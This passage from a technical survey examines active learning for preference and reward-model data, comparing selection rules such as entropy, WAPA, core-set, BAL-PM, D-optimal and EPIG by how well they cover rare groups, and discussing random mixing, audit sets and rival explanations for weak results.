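Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether a learner finds groups that are missing from its starting labels. In one task, it had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of the training comments, but all its starting examples of hate speech targeted Muslims. In the other, it had to find rare news articles about world affairs and sport, starting with no sports articles. The uncertainty-based learner then chose 1,000 items whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The figures are averages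 over 25 runs.

| Data | Measure | Random selection | Uncertainty-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, one colour rare | Accuracy gap between colours | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Letters, colour tied to letter | Accuracy gap between colours | 10.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Coloured digits | Labels needed for 60% worst-group accuracy | Never reached it | 350 |
| News articles | Share of the omitted topic found | 56% | 90% |
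| Hate speech | Share found for the omitted religions | 17% | 2% |

In the letter experiment, information gain narrowed the gaps without using the colours as group labels. It did slightly better than sampling equal numbers of each colour when one colour was rare (a gap of 2.4 points), and much better when colour was tied to the letter (10.3 points). There, a sample with equal numbers of red and blue letters still contained few that broke the pattern, which were the ones the network needed. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues ran only three repetitions, and the task suits the method because a letter's shape always determines the answer, whereas no amount of labelling settles the 80/20 question in that way.

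A shortage of labels from the omitted religions can't fully explain the hate speech result. Silcock and Löwe attribute it to a missed region, because the classifier classifies comments about those religions as not hateful with high confidence. Yet the uncertainty-based learner labelled about 27 hateful comments against those religions, compared with about 8 expected under random selection. Its final classifier also missed far more hate speech of every kind, and found only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, compared with 49% under random selection. A rule that picks comments unlike those already labelled found 55% of the hate speech against the omitted religions.

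Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also warn that selection can miss regions among the cases that contradict the colour pattern, but uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on the digits. Their own method averages uncertainty over the items from each source, such as a hospital or a camera, and queries items from the source with the highest average. It reached 60% worst-group accuracy with 67 labels. On tissue images from five hospitals, it needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, compared with 370 for ordinary entropy sampling and 464 for sampling the hospitals equally.

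A method that scores uncertainty with the right-hand term of Houlsby and colleagues' formula may transfer badly to preferences. That term measures the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the true model. If one group of people is evenly split on many questions, the group's average score stays high, and the learner keeps asking that group without learning more.

In *ReSGrAL*, van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno tested uncertainty sampling on the Adult Income dataset, where a model predicts from 45,222 people's records whether each has a high income. They measured the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes. With uncertainty sampling, this difference could grow faster than accuracy, and it sometimes exceeded the difference in the full dataset. Choosing uncertain cases separately within each of 13 occupational groups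 slowed the growth without reducing accuracy. After 200 labels, the difference was 0.175 with this method and 0.275 with a rule that favours typical cases.

This measure isn't an error rate. If men in the data have high incomes more often, a model that learns faster will show a larger difference sooner. So the model's difference is clear evidence against the selection rule only to the extent that it exceeds the difference in the data.

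The starting labels can matter as much as the selection rule. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) tried 150 starting sets drawn from ProPublica's data and concluded that active learning perpetuates group biases in those sets, so researchers should correct the biases before starting active learning.

### Worst-off people in preference data

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test on preferences. They simulated people with written profiles and used a small language model to predict each person's choice between two answers. A selection rule could replace 20% of the predictions with the person's true choice. They then scored the accuracy of each person's labels from 0 to 100, counting each replacement as perfect.

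Across four collections of people, selecting by entropy raised the average score by 1.1 to 1.2 points more than random selection did. For the worst-off tenth of people, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.6. Entropy-based selection directs queries to people for whom the model's predictions are uncertain, but the worst-served people include many for whom its predictions are confident and wrong.

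Their own method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), chooses the person and the comparison together:

1. The small model gives a probability $\hat p$ that a particular person prefers the first answer.
2. Three larger language models predict the same choice. Their average, $\hat\mu$, stands in for the unknown true probability.
3. WAPA estimates the squared error that a real answer would remove, $s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$.
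4. It multiplies $s$ by the person's priority weight $w$ and by $(U+0.5)^{\rho-1}$, where $U$ is the estimated accuracy of that person's labels so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. A setting of $\rho=1$ ignores $U$, and lower values favour people with poor labels.
5. It asks the query with the highest result, updates that person's $U$, and repeats until the budget runs out.
6. A chatbot trains with DPO on the real answers, and on the small model's predictions everywhere else.

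The third step catches confident mistakes that entropy misses. If the small model predicts 0.8 and the larger models' predictions average 0.2, then $s=0.2\times0.04+0.8\times0.64=0.52$. A prediction of 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, but its $s$ is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict.

With $\rho=1$ and equal weights, WAPA beat random selection by 4.7 to 4.9 points on average and by 4.8 to 5.7 points for the worst-off tenth. With other settings, chatbots trained on data selected by WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting people's choices that labelling everything would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for entropy-based selection.

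WAPA depends on the larger models capturing something about the person that the small one misses. If all four rely on the same stereotype about people with a certain profile, $s$ is low and the method does not correct the error. The tests simulated people from written profiles, and these simulated people are probably easier to predict than real ones.

### Selecting annotators

Other methods choose annotators for different reasons, and some could make under-representation worse. In Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the learner picks a conversation and a "teacher" together. All teachers share one reward function but differ in rationality, a number $\beta_j\ge0$ that multiplies the difference in score:

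$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

The model lets rationality vary by topic, because someone may know more about music than about law. It cannot represent a person who knows the topic well but has different preferences from the majority. In the 80/20 example, the shared reward is higher for A, so the best-fitting rationality $\beta_j$ for someone who always picks B is zero. The learner would therefore class the whole minority as random guessers, and because the information in an answer is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, it would stop asking them about that topic.

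*ACTOR* (2023) avoids this by giving each annotator a separate output in the network before choosing both the annotator and the item. The separate outputs also estimated uncertainty better than a single shared output.

Choosing annotators helps less if the model still produces one shared answer. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) tested rules that choose annotators as well as items. On two datasets, DICES and MFTC, these rules worked best for the worst-off annotators. On a third dataset, about hate speech, every method scored zero on one measure for the worst-off 10%, because those annotators always disagreed with the single label derived from the model's predictions.

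*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for opinion surveys. In each round, the software picks the most informative question, groups similar respondents into clusters, and asks only the person at the centre of each cluster. A neural network then predicts the other respondents' answers. On a US election survey, with 10% of respondents asked per round, the method's predictions were 17% more accurate than those of the best alternative after one round, and 13% more accurate after four.

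Filling in people's answers from those of similar people works worst for those who resemble nobody else. In one test, Ding and colleagues looked at the 5% of respondents whose predictions improved most when the software had their real answers. When the software asked 10% of respondents, it predicted 32% of this group's answers correctly, against 49% for everyone. When it asked half of the respondents, it predicted 56% of the group's answers correctly, against 51% for everyone.

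Modelling groups may help the worst-off group more than actively choosing queries does. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares active and passive sampling in a learner that already models groups. It reports the worst-off group's distortion, which is 1 when no utility is lost. Active sampling lowered this distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.099 to 1.070 in a study of completion ratings. These gains were smaller than those from modelling groups, and part of them may come from a difference in how the active and passive versions scale their scores.

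### Equal error or representation in proportion to use

A company that knows which groups its users belong to still has to decide how to divide its labels among them. Suppose one group makes up 80% of users and another 20%, and the company wants to estimate what share of each group prefers A. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points if about half of each group prefers A.

| Division of 1,000 answers | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
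|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use (800 and 200) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Equal numbers (500 and 500) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the labels in proportion to each group's use gives the best estimate for the whole population but leaves the smaller group with twice the error of the larger. Giving each group the same number of labels removes that difference but reduces overall precision as much as losing about a quarter of the labels would. Proportional division suits a company that cares about the average user. Equal error is easier to defend when mistakes are serious for the person affected, as with medical advice, because a mistake harms a patient just as much when they belong to a small group.

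Sampling equal numbers from each group can mislead a reward model that has no group parameters. If the smaller group consists of the people who always prefer B, the model's single predicted probability that A is preferred moves from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still wrong for everyone. Importance weights would only return the prediction to 0.8.

A company also cannot always achieve equal error. If 95% of one group agree on a question and another group is split 60 to 40, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. A learner that kept querying whichever group had the higher error would spend its whole budget on the second group without closing the gap. It makes more sense to equalise only the part of the error that more answers can remove.

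Extra answers don't help a group if the answers are prejudiced. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compares five selection strategies on biased labels. One strategy reserves a set share of its queries for the disadvantaged group.

WAPA has explicit settings for whom to prioritize, with $\rho$ for people whose labels are poor and a weight for a group that the company names. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 with equal weights raised the worst-off tenth's label accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Doubling the weight of a named tenth of people, with $\rho=1$, raised that group's accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget and lowered accuracy for the worst-off. When Ding and colleagues trained chatbots on the resulting data from two of the collections, finding the wrong labels mattered more than deciding whose to correct first. Four different settings changed each measure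 by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA's advantage over random selection and entropy was at least 0.37.

All these rules choose among people the company has already recruited. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing from survey practice during recruitment, by defining the target population, setting quotas for its subgroups and using several channels to reach people whom one channel would miss.

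## Selection rules that keep the sample representative

Engineers can also limit the skew during data collection by changing the selection rule. Rules designed for this still favour informative queries, but they also preserve some property of the sample, such as its closeness to the pool or its variety. For example, Tang and colleagues' rule penalises queries that pull the sample away from the target cases. The cases a rule can still miss depend on which property it preserves.

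### Similarity to the pool

Density weighting multiplies a query's informativeness by its average similarity to the pool, so a single odd case is less likely to win on uncertainty alone. Burr Settles and Mark Craven proposed the usual form in 2008:

$$\text{score}(x)=u(x)\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathrm{sim}(x,x_n)\Big)^{\beta},$$

where $u(x)$ is a measure such as predictive entropy and $\beta$ sets how much the similarity matters. The learner computes the similarities once, updates $u$ after each round, and asks about the case with the highest product.

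Suppose the pool has eight prompts, placed on a line by their features. Three cooking prompts are at 0, 1 and 2, four travel prompts are at 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a garbled prompt is at 20. The learner has already asked about the prompt at 1. Two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they are at most 2 apart and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=1$. The table compares one candidate from each group, with invented uncertainties. The last two columns show how far the pool's prompts would be from their nearest labelled prompt if the learner asked about that candidate.

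| Candidate | Uncertainty | Average similarity | Product | Largest distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, at 2 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 18 | 4.6 |
| Travel, at 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 13 | 2.4 |
| Garbled, at 20 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 7 | 3.0 |

Plain uncertainty sampling picks the garbled text, and density weighting picks the travel prompt.

However, density weighting treats a small group of important cases much like an outlier. In the earlier example, the emergencies that the reward model confidently misjudged made up 2% of prompts and had about half the entropy of a near-tie. If prompts count as similar only to others of their own kind, density weighting multiplies an emergency's score by 0.02 and an ordinary near-tie's by 0.98. The near-tie then scores over 100 times as high instead of about twice as high, so the emergencies become even harder to find.

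Rarity is also a poor guide to relevance. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that a rare case can share high-level features with common ones, so its label may reveal a lot about their labels. They add that density can fail to identify unrepresentative cases when the data have many features.

### Distance to the nearest labelled case

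Core-set selection ignores uncertainty and tries to leave no part of the pool far from a labelled case. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose a batch $S$ of at most $b$ new cases to add to the labelled set $S_0$ by solving

$$\min_{|S|\le b}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S_0\cup S}\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j).$$

The largest remaining distance is the covering radius. Finding the exact minimum is slow, so a greedy method approximates it:

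1. The learner measures the distance from every unlabelled case to its nearest labelled one.
2. It adds the case with the largest distance to the batch.
3. It updates the distances and repeats until the batch is full.

The resulting radius is at most twice the best possible one. In the eight-prompt example, the greedy method picks the garbled text, which reduces the largest distance to 7. It next picks the travel prompt at 8. Garbled text then makes up a third of the labelled prompts but only an eighth of the pool, so covering the pool evenly doesn't preserve its proportions.

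The problem grows when the pool contains more outliers. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the greedy method first collected atypical photographs, such as an overexposed sunset and birds half hidden by fences. When the researchers added corrupted images to the pool, the method collected noisy and blurry ones.

Sener and Savarese justify the method with a bound on the average loss over the pool. If the model has no loss on the labelled cases, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$

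$$\hat R\le\delta\,(\lambda^{\ell}+\lambda^{\eta}LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $L$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ is the number of classes. The two $\lambda$ terms limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance.

That bound is weak support for using core-sets on preference data. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows that for common losses the proof requires every labelled case to have a certain label. A comparison on which annotators split 60 to 40 doesn't meet this requirement. In Equilbey's experiments on two pools of digit images, where labels are far less ambiguous, the bounds that could be computed without the pool's labels were still too loose to be informative. A smaller radius also didn't reliably go with a smaller gap between the loss on the pool and the loss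 on the labelled sample.

Minimising the mean distance worked better and gave higher accuracy than random selection on both image pools. In the eight-prompt example, this version picks the travel prompt at 7 because one distant prompt has little effect on the mean.

Other fixes still aim for coverage but tolerate outliers. Sener and Savarese describe a variant that may leave a few cases uncovered. If it can ignore one prompt in the example, it ignores the garbled text and covers the rest to within a distance of 2. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023) picks at random from the farthest cases instead of always taking the farthest. If there are 10 outliers and it picks from the 15 farthest cases, each pick has at least a one-in-three chance of being an ordinary case. Another method that Equilbey summarises draws a ball of fixed radius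 around each labelled case and tries to cover as much of the pool as possible. With a radius of 2, asking about the travel prompt at 7 covers four more prompts, while asking about the garbled text covers only that text.

A selection rule that can exclude ten garbled prompts as outliers can also exclude the same number of prompts about emergencies. Plain core-set selection would probably include the emergency prompts if their features set them apart, because it selects by distance and is unaffected by the reward model's misplaced confidence. But distance alone can't distinguish a worthless outlier from a rare case that matters, so someone has to look at the isolated prompts before discarding them.

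### Variety of prompts

Melo and colleagues designed their rule, Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), to avoid the repeated prompts that plain expected information gain selects. In the first batch they examined, that rule had chosen some Reddit posts more than ten times. BAL-PM adds the entropy of the chosen prompts to the reward model's uncertainty, which rewards spreading the queries out. For a prompt $x$ with answers $A$ and $B$, its score simplifies to

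$$U(x,A,B)+\beta\Big(\log D(x)-\frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\Big).$$

$U$ is the ensemble's estimate of what it could learn from the query. $D(x)$ measures how far prompt $x$ is from its neighbours, $n(x)$ counts the chosen prompts nearby, and $d$ is the number of features. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. The method works as follows:

1. A language model converts every prompt into features, and the software computes each $D(x)$. It does this only once.
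2. The ensemble trains on the answers so far and estimates $U$ for each candidate.
3. The learner picks the candidate with the highest score and adds 1 to $n$ for every prompt near it. It repeats this until it has a batch of 320.
4. Annotators answer the batch, and the ensemble trains again.

The first pick near a prompt lowers the bracket by $1/d$, the second by $1/(2d)$ and the tenth by $1/(10d)$. This discourages duplicates within a batch without retraining the ensemble after every pick.

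The main tests used a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and the learner drew its queries from a Reddit dataset of 92,858 summary comparisons. The baselines were random selection and several rules based on expected information gain. BAL-PM's 33% saving over random selection was measured on held-out Reddit comparisons, where plain information gain saved nothing. The saving was 31% to 33% with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a reward model trained on the full dataset.

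The 68% saving comes from a test on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, with every training query drawn from Reddit. Plain information gain also beat random selection there. Variety seems to help most when the reward model judges data from outside its pool, although this is only one such test. The savings also don't count the 33,083 labelled Reddit comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. Every method used these labels, so the comparison is fair, but a company starting without any would also need to buy some for validation.

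BAL-PM can favour outliers, because isolated prompts have a large $D(x)$. In the eight-prompt example, the garbled text is 13 units from its second-nearest neighbour, compared with 1 unit for the travel prompt at 7. If $D$ uses that neighbour, the bracketed term for the garbled text is $\ln 13\approx2.6$ higher than for the travel prompt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly if the language model scatters them across the feature space.

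They left open whether the better reward models would also produce better chatbots, apart from a toy simulation in which they did. Some later methods choose data for the chatbot itself. One is ActiveDPO, cited by Ding and colleagues, which chooses data using gradients of the reward implied by the chatbot. Results from Melikidze and colleagues suggest that the distinction between the reward model and the chatbot matters. With one information-seeking rule, InfoMax, the reward model's benchmark score rose by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. But the chatbot's average score on four benchmarks rose by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs.

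### Coverage of the feature space

A varied set of prompts can still produce repetitive comparisons, for example if the two answers always differ in length. Shen and colleagues therefore look at the difference in features between the answers. If $X_i$ is that difference for comparison $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, their rule picks the batch with the largest

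$$\det\Big(\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,X_iX_i^{\top}\Big).$$

The sum is the Fisher information from the whole batch, and statisticians call a design that maximises its determinant D-optimal. Another version adds the information from earlier answers before computing the determinant.

With two features, the determinant is zero if all the comparisons differ in the same direction. Suppose the batch already contains a near-tie with $X=(2,0)$, and the learner can add one more comparison:

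| Added comparison | Predicted chance of a win | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 50% | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | 50% | 1.00 |
| $(0,2)$ | 90% | 0.36 |
| $(0,4)$ | 90% | 1.44 |

A fairly predictable comparison that varies a new feature is more informative than another near-tie on a feature already covered. A larger difference in features can also offset the information lost when the answer is more predictable. With one feature, the information is proportional to $u^2\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the predicted difference in score. This peaks at $u\approx2.4$, where the higher-scoring response has a 92% chance of being preferred. Near-ties and comparisons with nearly certain outcomes are both less informative, which is why Shen and colleagues recommend comparisons with moderate reward differences.

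One study compared eight methods on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless answers, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round began with 500 prompts drawn at random, and the selection rule chose only among answers to those prompts. The study's two D-optimal rules gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results further.

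Their system could also compare answers to different prompts. 500 prompts with ten answers each allow 22,500 comparisons within prompts and millions across them. Cross-prompt comparisons usually improved efficiency, and helped entropy-based selection most. But the labels came from a reward model, which can score any two answers on one scale. People may find it much harder to judge whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem. Cross-prompt comparisons also make the sample less representative of the target cases, because a chatbot's reward model mainly has to rank answers to the same prompt.

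The rule can't cover a distinction that the language model's features don't record, such as whether a detailed answer suits an emergency. It also doesn't account for how much each feature varies in real use. Multiplying one feature by 10 multiplies the determinant of every possible batch by 100, so the rule still selects the same batch. The rule can therefore cover a feature that rarely matters to users as thoroughly as one that matters every day.

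Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to D-optimal rules on other grounds. These rules reduce uncertainty about score differences even when the learner already knows which answer is better. Zhao and Jun instead pick the comparison with the largest

$$(\text{half-width of the confidence interval})-|\text{estimated difference in score}|.$$

An estimate of 3 ± 2 gets a value of −1 because the whole interval is above zero. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 gets a value of 0.3, so it ranks first even though its interval is narrower.

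On Anthropic's preference data, averaged over 50 runs, D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun's rule did well throughout, but it isn't designed to keep the sample representative. It drops comparisons once it has determined their order, so it concentrates on near-ties as learning continues.

### Relevance to the target cases

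All these rules work without a description of the cases where the reward model will be used. Bickford Smith and colleagues' rule, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), requires one. It scores a query by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the answer to a random target case:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x^*\sim\text{target}}\Big[H[y^*\mid x^*]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[y^*\mid x^*,x,y]\Big].$$

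The left-hand entropy is the learner's current uncertainty about the target answer $y^*$, and the right-hand one is what should remain after it learns the answer $y$ to query $x$. To estimate this:

1. Engineers collect a sample of target cases, which don't need labels.
2. For each candidate and each target case, the learner computes the probability of every combination of answers, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible.
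3. It measures how far those probabilities are from what they would be if the two answers were unrelated.
4. It averages the result over the target cases and asks about the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a learner assigns a 50% chance that people like rhyme in poems and, independently, a 50% chance that they like bulleted lists in answers. People's choices match their taste 90% of the time on rhyme and 80% on lists. The table gives the value of one query in bits.

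| Selection rule | Query about rhyme | Query about lists |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| EPIG, 5% of target cases depend on rhyme and 95% on lists | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| EPIG, 60% depend on rhyme and 40% on lists | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Expected information gain picks rhyme whether or not users ever ask for poems. EPIG picks lists if the target cases are mostly about lists.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification. On artificial data with a pool of 100,000 cases, expected information gain did much worse than random selection because it kept choosing extreme cases. EPIG handled the pool well. Enlarging the pool made expected information gain perform worse, since a larger pool contains more extreme cases. EPIG also had a large advantage when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits.

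Earlier and later papers also support this approach. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to MacKay's 1992 work and reports promising first results when the target differs from the training data. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) found that EPIG beat random selection where expected information gain did not, and was less sensitive to the choice of model. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data. None of these papers tested the approach on human preferences, but Melo and colleagues suggest trying such prediction-based measures in BAL-PM.

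### If the target is wrong

EPIG can tolerate a moderate error in the target distribution. In the example, the first query is about lists as long as the assumed share of rhyme is below 23%, so guessing 15% instead of 5% doesn't change it. Guessing 60% would make the first queries about rhyme. After several answers about rhyme, another would add little and the learner would switch to lists, so a wrong guess of this kind mostly wastes labels.

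Leaving a group out of the target sample is worse. If that group's preferences are unrelated to everyone else's, queries about it have an EPIG of zero no matter how little the learner knows about it. The rule therefore never ranks those queries above others, and a larger budget doesn't help.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also ran EPIG with the pool in place of the target distribution, and it still did well on all three versions of their digit data. In the test with 1s and 7s, this meant that about 80% of the assumed target cases were irrelevant digits. The other 20% were relevant, though, so the result doesn't show how well EPIG works when the relevant cases are missing.

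EPIG measures relevance using the learner's own model, so even a perfect target sample can't correct a confident mistake. If every reward function in the model predicts the same 90% preference for detailed answers in emergencies, EPIG calculates that asking about them would provide no information, even if that prediction is wrong.

The $x^2$ example has the same problem. For normally distributed predictions, the formula in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) is equivalent to averaging

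$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$$

over the target cases, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the learner's predictions for the query and for the target case. A learner that assumes a straight line through zero gets the highest correlation at $x=1$, whichever target case it considers. EPIG therefore asks only about $x=1$, just as expected information gain does, and the slope again converges to 1 instead of 0.75.

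### A fixed share of random queries

In random mixing, the engineer draws a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the queries at random from the pool and lets the selection rule choose the rest. The random queries don't depend on the learner's predictions. In an artificial test in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), random queries reproduced the pool's distribution, while most active rules kept choosing points from two large clusters because their few starting labels had produced a wrong model.

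Take a budget of 10,000 labels with $\varepsilon=20\%$:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Training, chosen by the selection rule | 8,000 |
| Training, chosen at random | 1,000 |
| Audit set, chosen at random | 1,000 |

The 1,000 random training queries help cover rare kinds of prompts. A kind that makes up 0.3% of the pool has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The 1,000 queries would include about 20 emergencies, and the answers to about 18 of those would contradict the reward model's confident prediction.

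The random queries also make importance weights possible. They make up a ninth of the training queries, so if each query has an independent 1-in-9 chance of being picked at random, every candidate has a known chance of selection and no weight exceeds 9.

The audit set measures the reward model's accuracy. Engineers must keep it out of training and hide its answers from the selection rule. They should also draw it before active selection starts. If 30% of a pool of 100,000 comparisons are near-ties and the rule has already removed 8,000 of them, near-ties make up only about 24% of the remaining pool. A random sample from that pool would make the reward model look too accurate.

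For a reward model that agrees with annotators 80% of the time, the audit's 95% margins of error are:

| Audit answers | Margin for overall accuracy | Answers from a 2% group | Margin for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±5.0 points | 5 | ±35 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 20 | ±18 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.2 points | 80 | ±9 points |

The margins for the group assume that its accuracy is also 80%, and they are rough for small samples. A random sample of a thousand answers is enough to measure overall accuracy well, but it can reveal a failure in a small group only if the failure is large.

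If engineers can identify the group in advance, they can measure it more precisely with the same 1,000 audit labels. They could use 200 of the labels on emergencies and give those answers together a 2% weight in the overall average, matching the group's actual share. The group's margin of error falls from ±18 points to about ±6, while the overall margin rises only from ±2.5 to ±2.7.

Random mixing gives up some of the savings from active selection. If the rule saves a third of the labels, as BAL-PM did on Reddit, its 8,000 answers are as useful as about 12,000 random ones. Adding the random training answers brings the total to about 13,000, compared with 15,000 if the rule had chosen every query. This rough calculation suggests that an engineer can keep about 60% of the advantage over 10,000 random labels and still have an audit.

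Asking the selected questions again does not replace random queries. To obtain a statistical guarantee, one of Zhao and Jun's algorithms repeats all the queries from its main rounds and fits the final reward model only to the new answers. The selection rule still chose those questions, even though the new answers can't have influenced the choice.

### A representative pool is not a representative deployment

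An audit drawn from the pool measures accuracy on the pool, which can differ from accuracy in use. Suppose the pool comes from last year's prompts, of which 10% were about coding, and coding has since grown to 30% of use. If the reward model is right on 60% of coding comparisons and 90% of others, its accuracy is 87% on the pool but 81% in use. A larger audit of the old pool would estimate the 87% more precisely but would not correct for the change in use.

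If only the mix of topics has changed, engineers can correct the figure by reweighting the categories. But they need new comparisons if people now ask different kinds of coding questions, or if a retrained chatbot answers them differently. It is therefore better to sample recent prompts for each audit and have the current chatbot answer them, even if the training pool is older.

Privacy can prevent an audit, because an audit needs labels and a company may not be allowed to send its target cases to annotators. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that EPIG can still use these cases, since it doesn't need their labels. A company could therefore use private medical conversations to decide which public questions to ask, but it couldn't measure the reward model's accuracy on those conversations unless some users agreed to share them.

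## When random selection did as well or better, and whether sampling bias was the cause

An active learner can do worse than random selection even without sampling bias. To blame sampling bias, a researcher has to show that the chosen queries differed from the target cases and that this difference made the trained model worse. Sloman and colleagues could show both in their gamble simulations, because active selection did no lasting harm when the learner had the right model of choice. Comparisons on realistic tasks rarely include such a control. A tie with random selection is even weaker evidence of sampling bias, because it only means that the selection rule chose nothing especially useful.

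### Rival explanations

At least five other problems can stop active selection from beating random selection:

- Near-ties have noisy answers. If one answer leads another by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, about 15 votes are enough to expect a majority two standard errors away from an even split. If the lead is 0.1, it takes about 1,600.
- Batches can be redundant. A learner that picks 64 queries from one set of scores may pick many versions of the same question. Melo and colleagues' plain information-gain rule had this problem.
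- The learner's uncertainty estimates may be poor, so it asks about cases it already understands and skips others it has wrong.
- The two answers may differ too little in quality. Even a faultless judge can't teach a chatbot what to avoid by comparing two excellent answers.
- The pool may already be close to deployment. Random queries then have the right mix, which leaves little to improve.

Luck is a sixth possibility, since many studies train each model only three times.

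These explanations lead to different predictions. If sampling bias is the cause, the extra errors should fall mainly on the kinds of cases the selection rule neglected, and restoring the right mix of cases should reduce them. If the batches are redundant, removing duplicates should help, and if the answers are noisy, collecting several votes per query should help. A pool that resembles deployment can explain why active selection only tied with random selection, but not why it did clearly worse.

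Near-ties can also be a good choice. Zhao and Jun want the learner to order every pair correctly, and close pairs need the most labels for that. One of their examples has $d$ unrelated comparisons, with a true score difference of 1 in all but one, where the difference is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that always shrinks the widest confidence interval measures every comparison as precisely as the hardest one, so it needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. Their own rule stops labeling the easy comparisons once their order is clear, and needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

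Zhao and Jun's proof assumes that the learner's model is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. Their measure also counts a mistake about two nearly equal answers as heavily as any other mistake. A company that wants a better chatbot may not care which of those two answers ranks first, so labels that improve results on this measure could be of no use to the company.

### Early tests on games, robots and traffic

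As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that active selection made performance worse than random selection on some tasks. Their software generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as it needed, then requested labels for those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They called this rule a crude approximation. To test it, they ran an ablation that kept the ensemble but picked the pairs at random. They ran the ablation five times per robot task with 700 labels and about three times per Atari game with 5,500.

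Noisy labels can't explain why random selection did as well or better, because a program generated the labels from the true reward. Poor uncertainty estimates are a more plausible cause. If each reward model casts a yes-or-no vote and $p$ is the share that prefers the first clip, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. With three reward models, this is 0 when they all agree and 0.22 when they split two to one, so it can't rank pairs within either group. Sampling bias could also be the cause, since the pairs that split the ensemble may show unusual moments of play, but the ablation doesn't separate the two explanations.

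The same experiments may also show sampling bias from a different source. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only matched a synthetic set that was 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could have concentrated their labels in narrow parts of the game. Work schedules, rather than the selection rule, would then have caused the skew. They also mention labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors, so the cause remains open.

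Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) give a more detailed comparison in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learner never acts in the environment while it trains. It picks pairs of short segments from recorded behaviour, and a program again labels each pair according to the true reward. The learner fits a reward model to these labels, uses it to score the whole recording, and trains a policy on the result.

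The experiments tested each of two selection rules, disagreement and expected information gain, with each of two ways of measuring uncertainty, an ensemble and dropout. Dropout makes repeated predictions with a single network while randomly switching off parts of it. In the table, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of a policy that acts at random. Each figure is an average of three runs.

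| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
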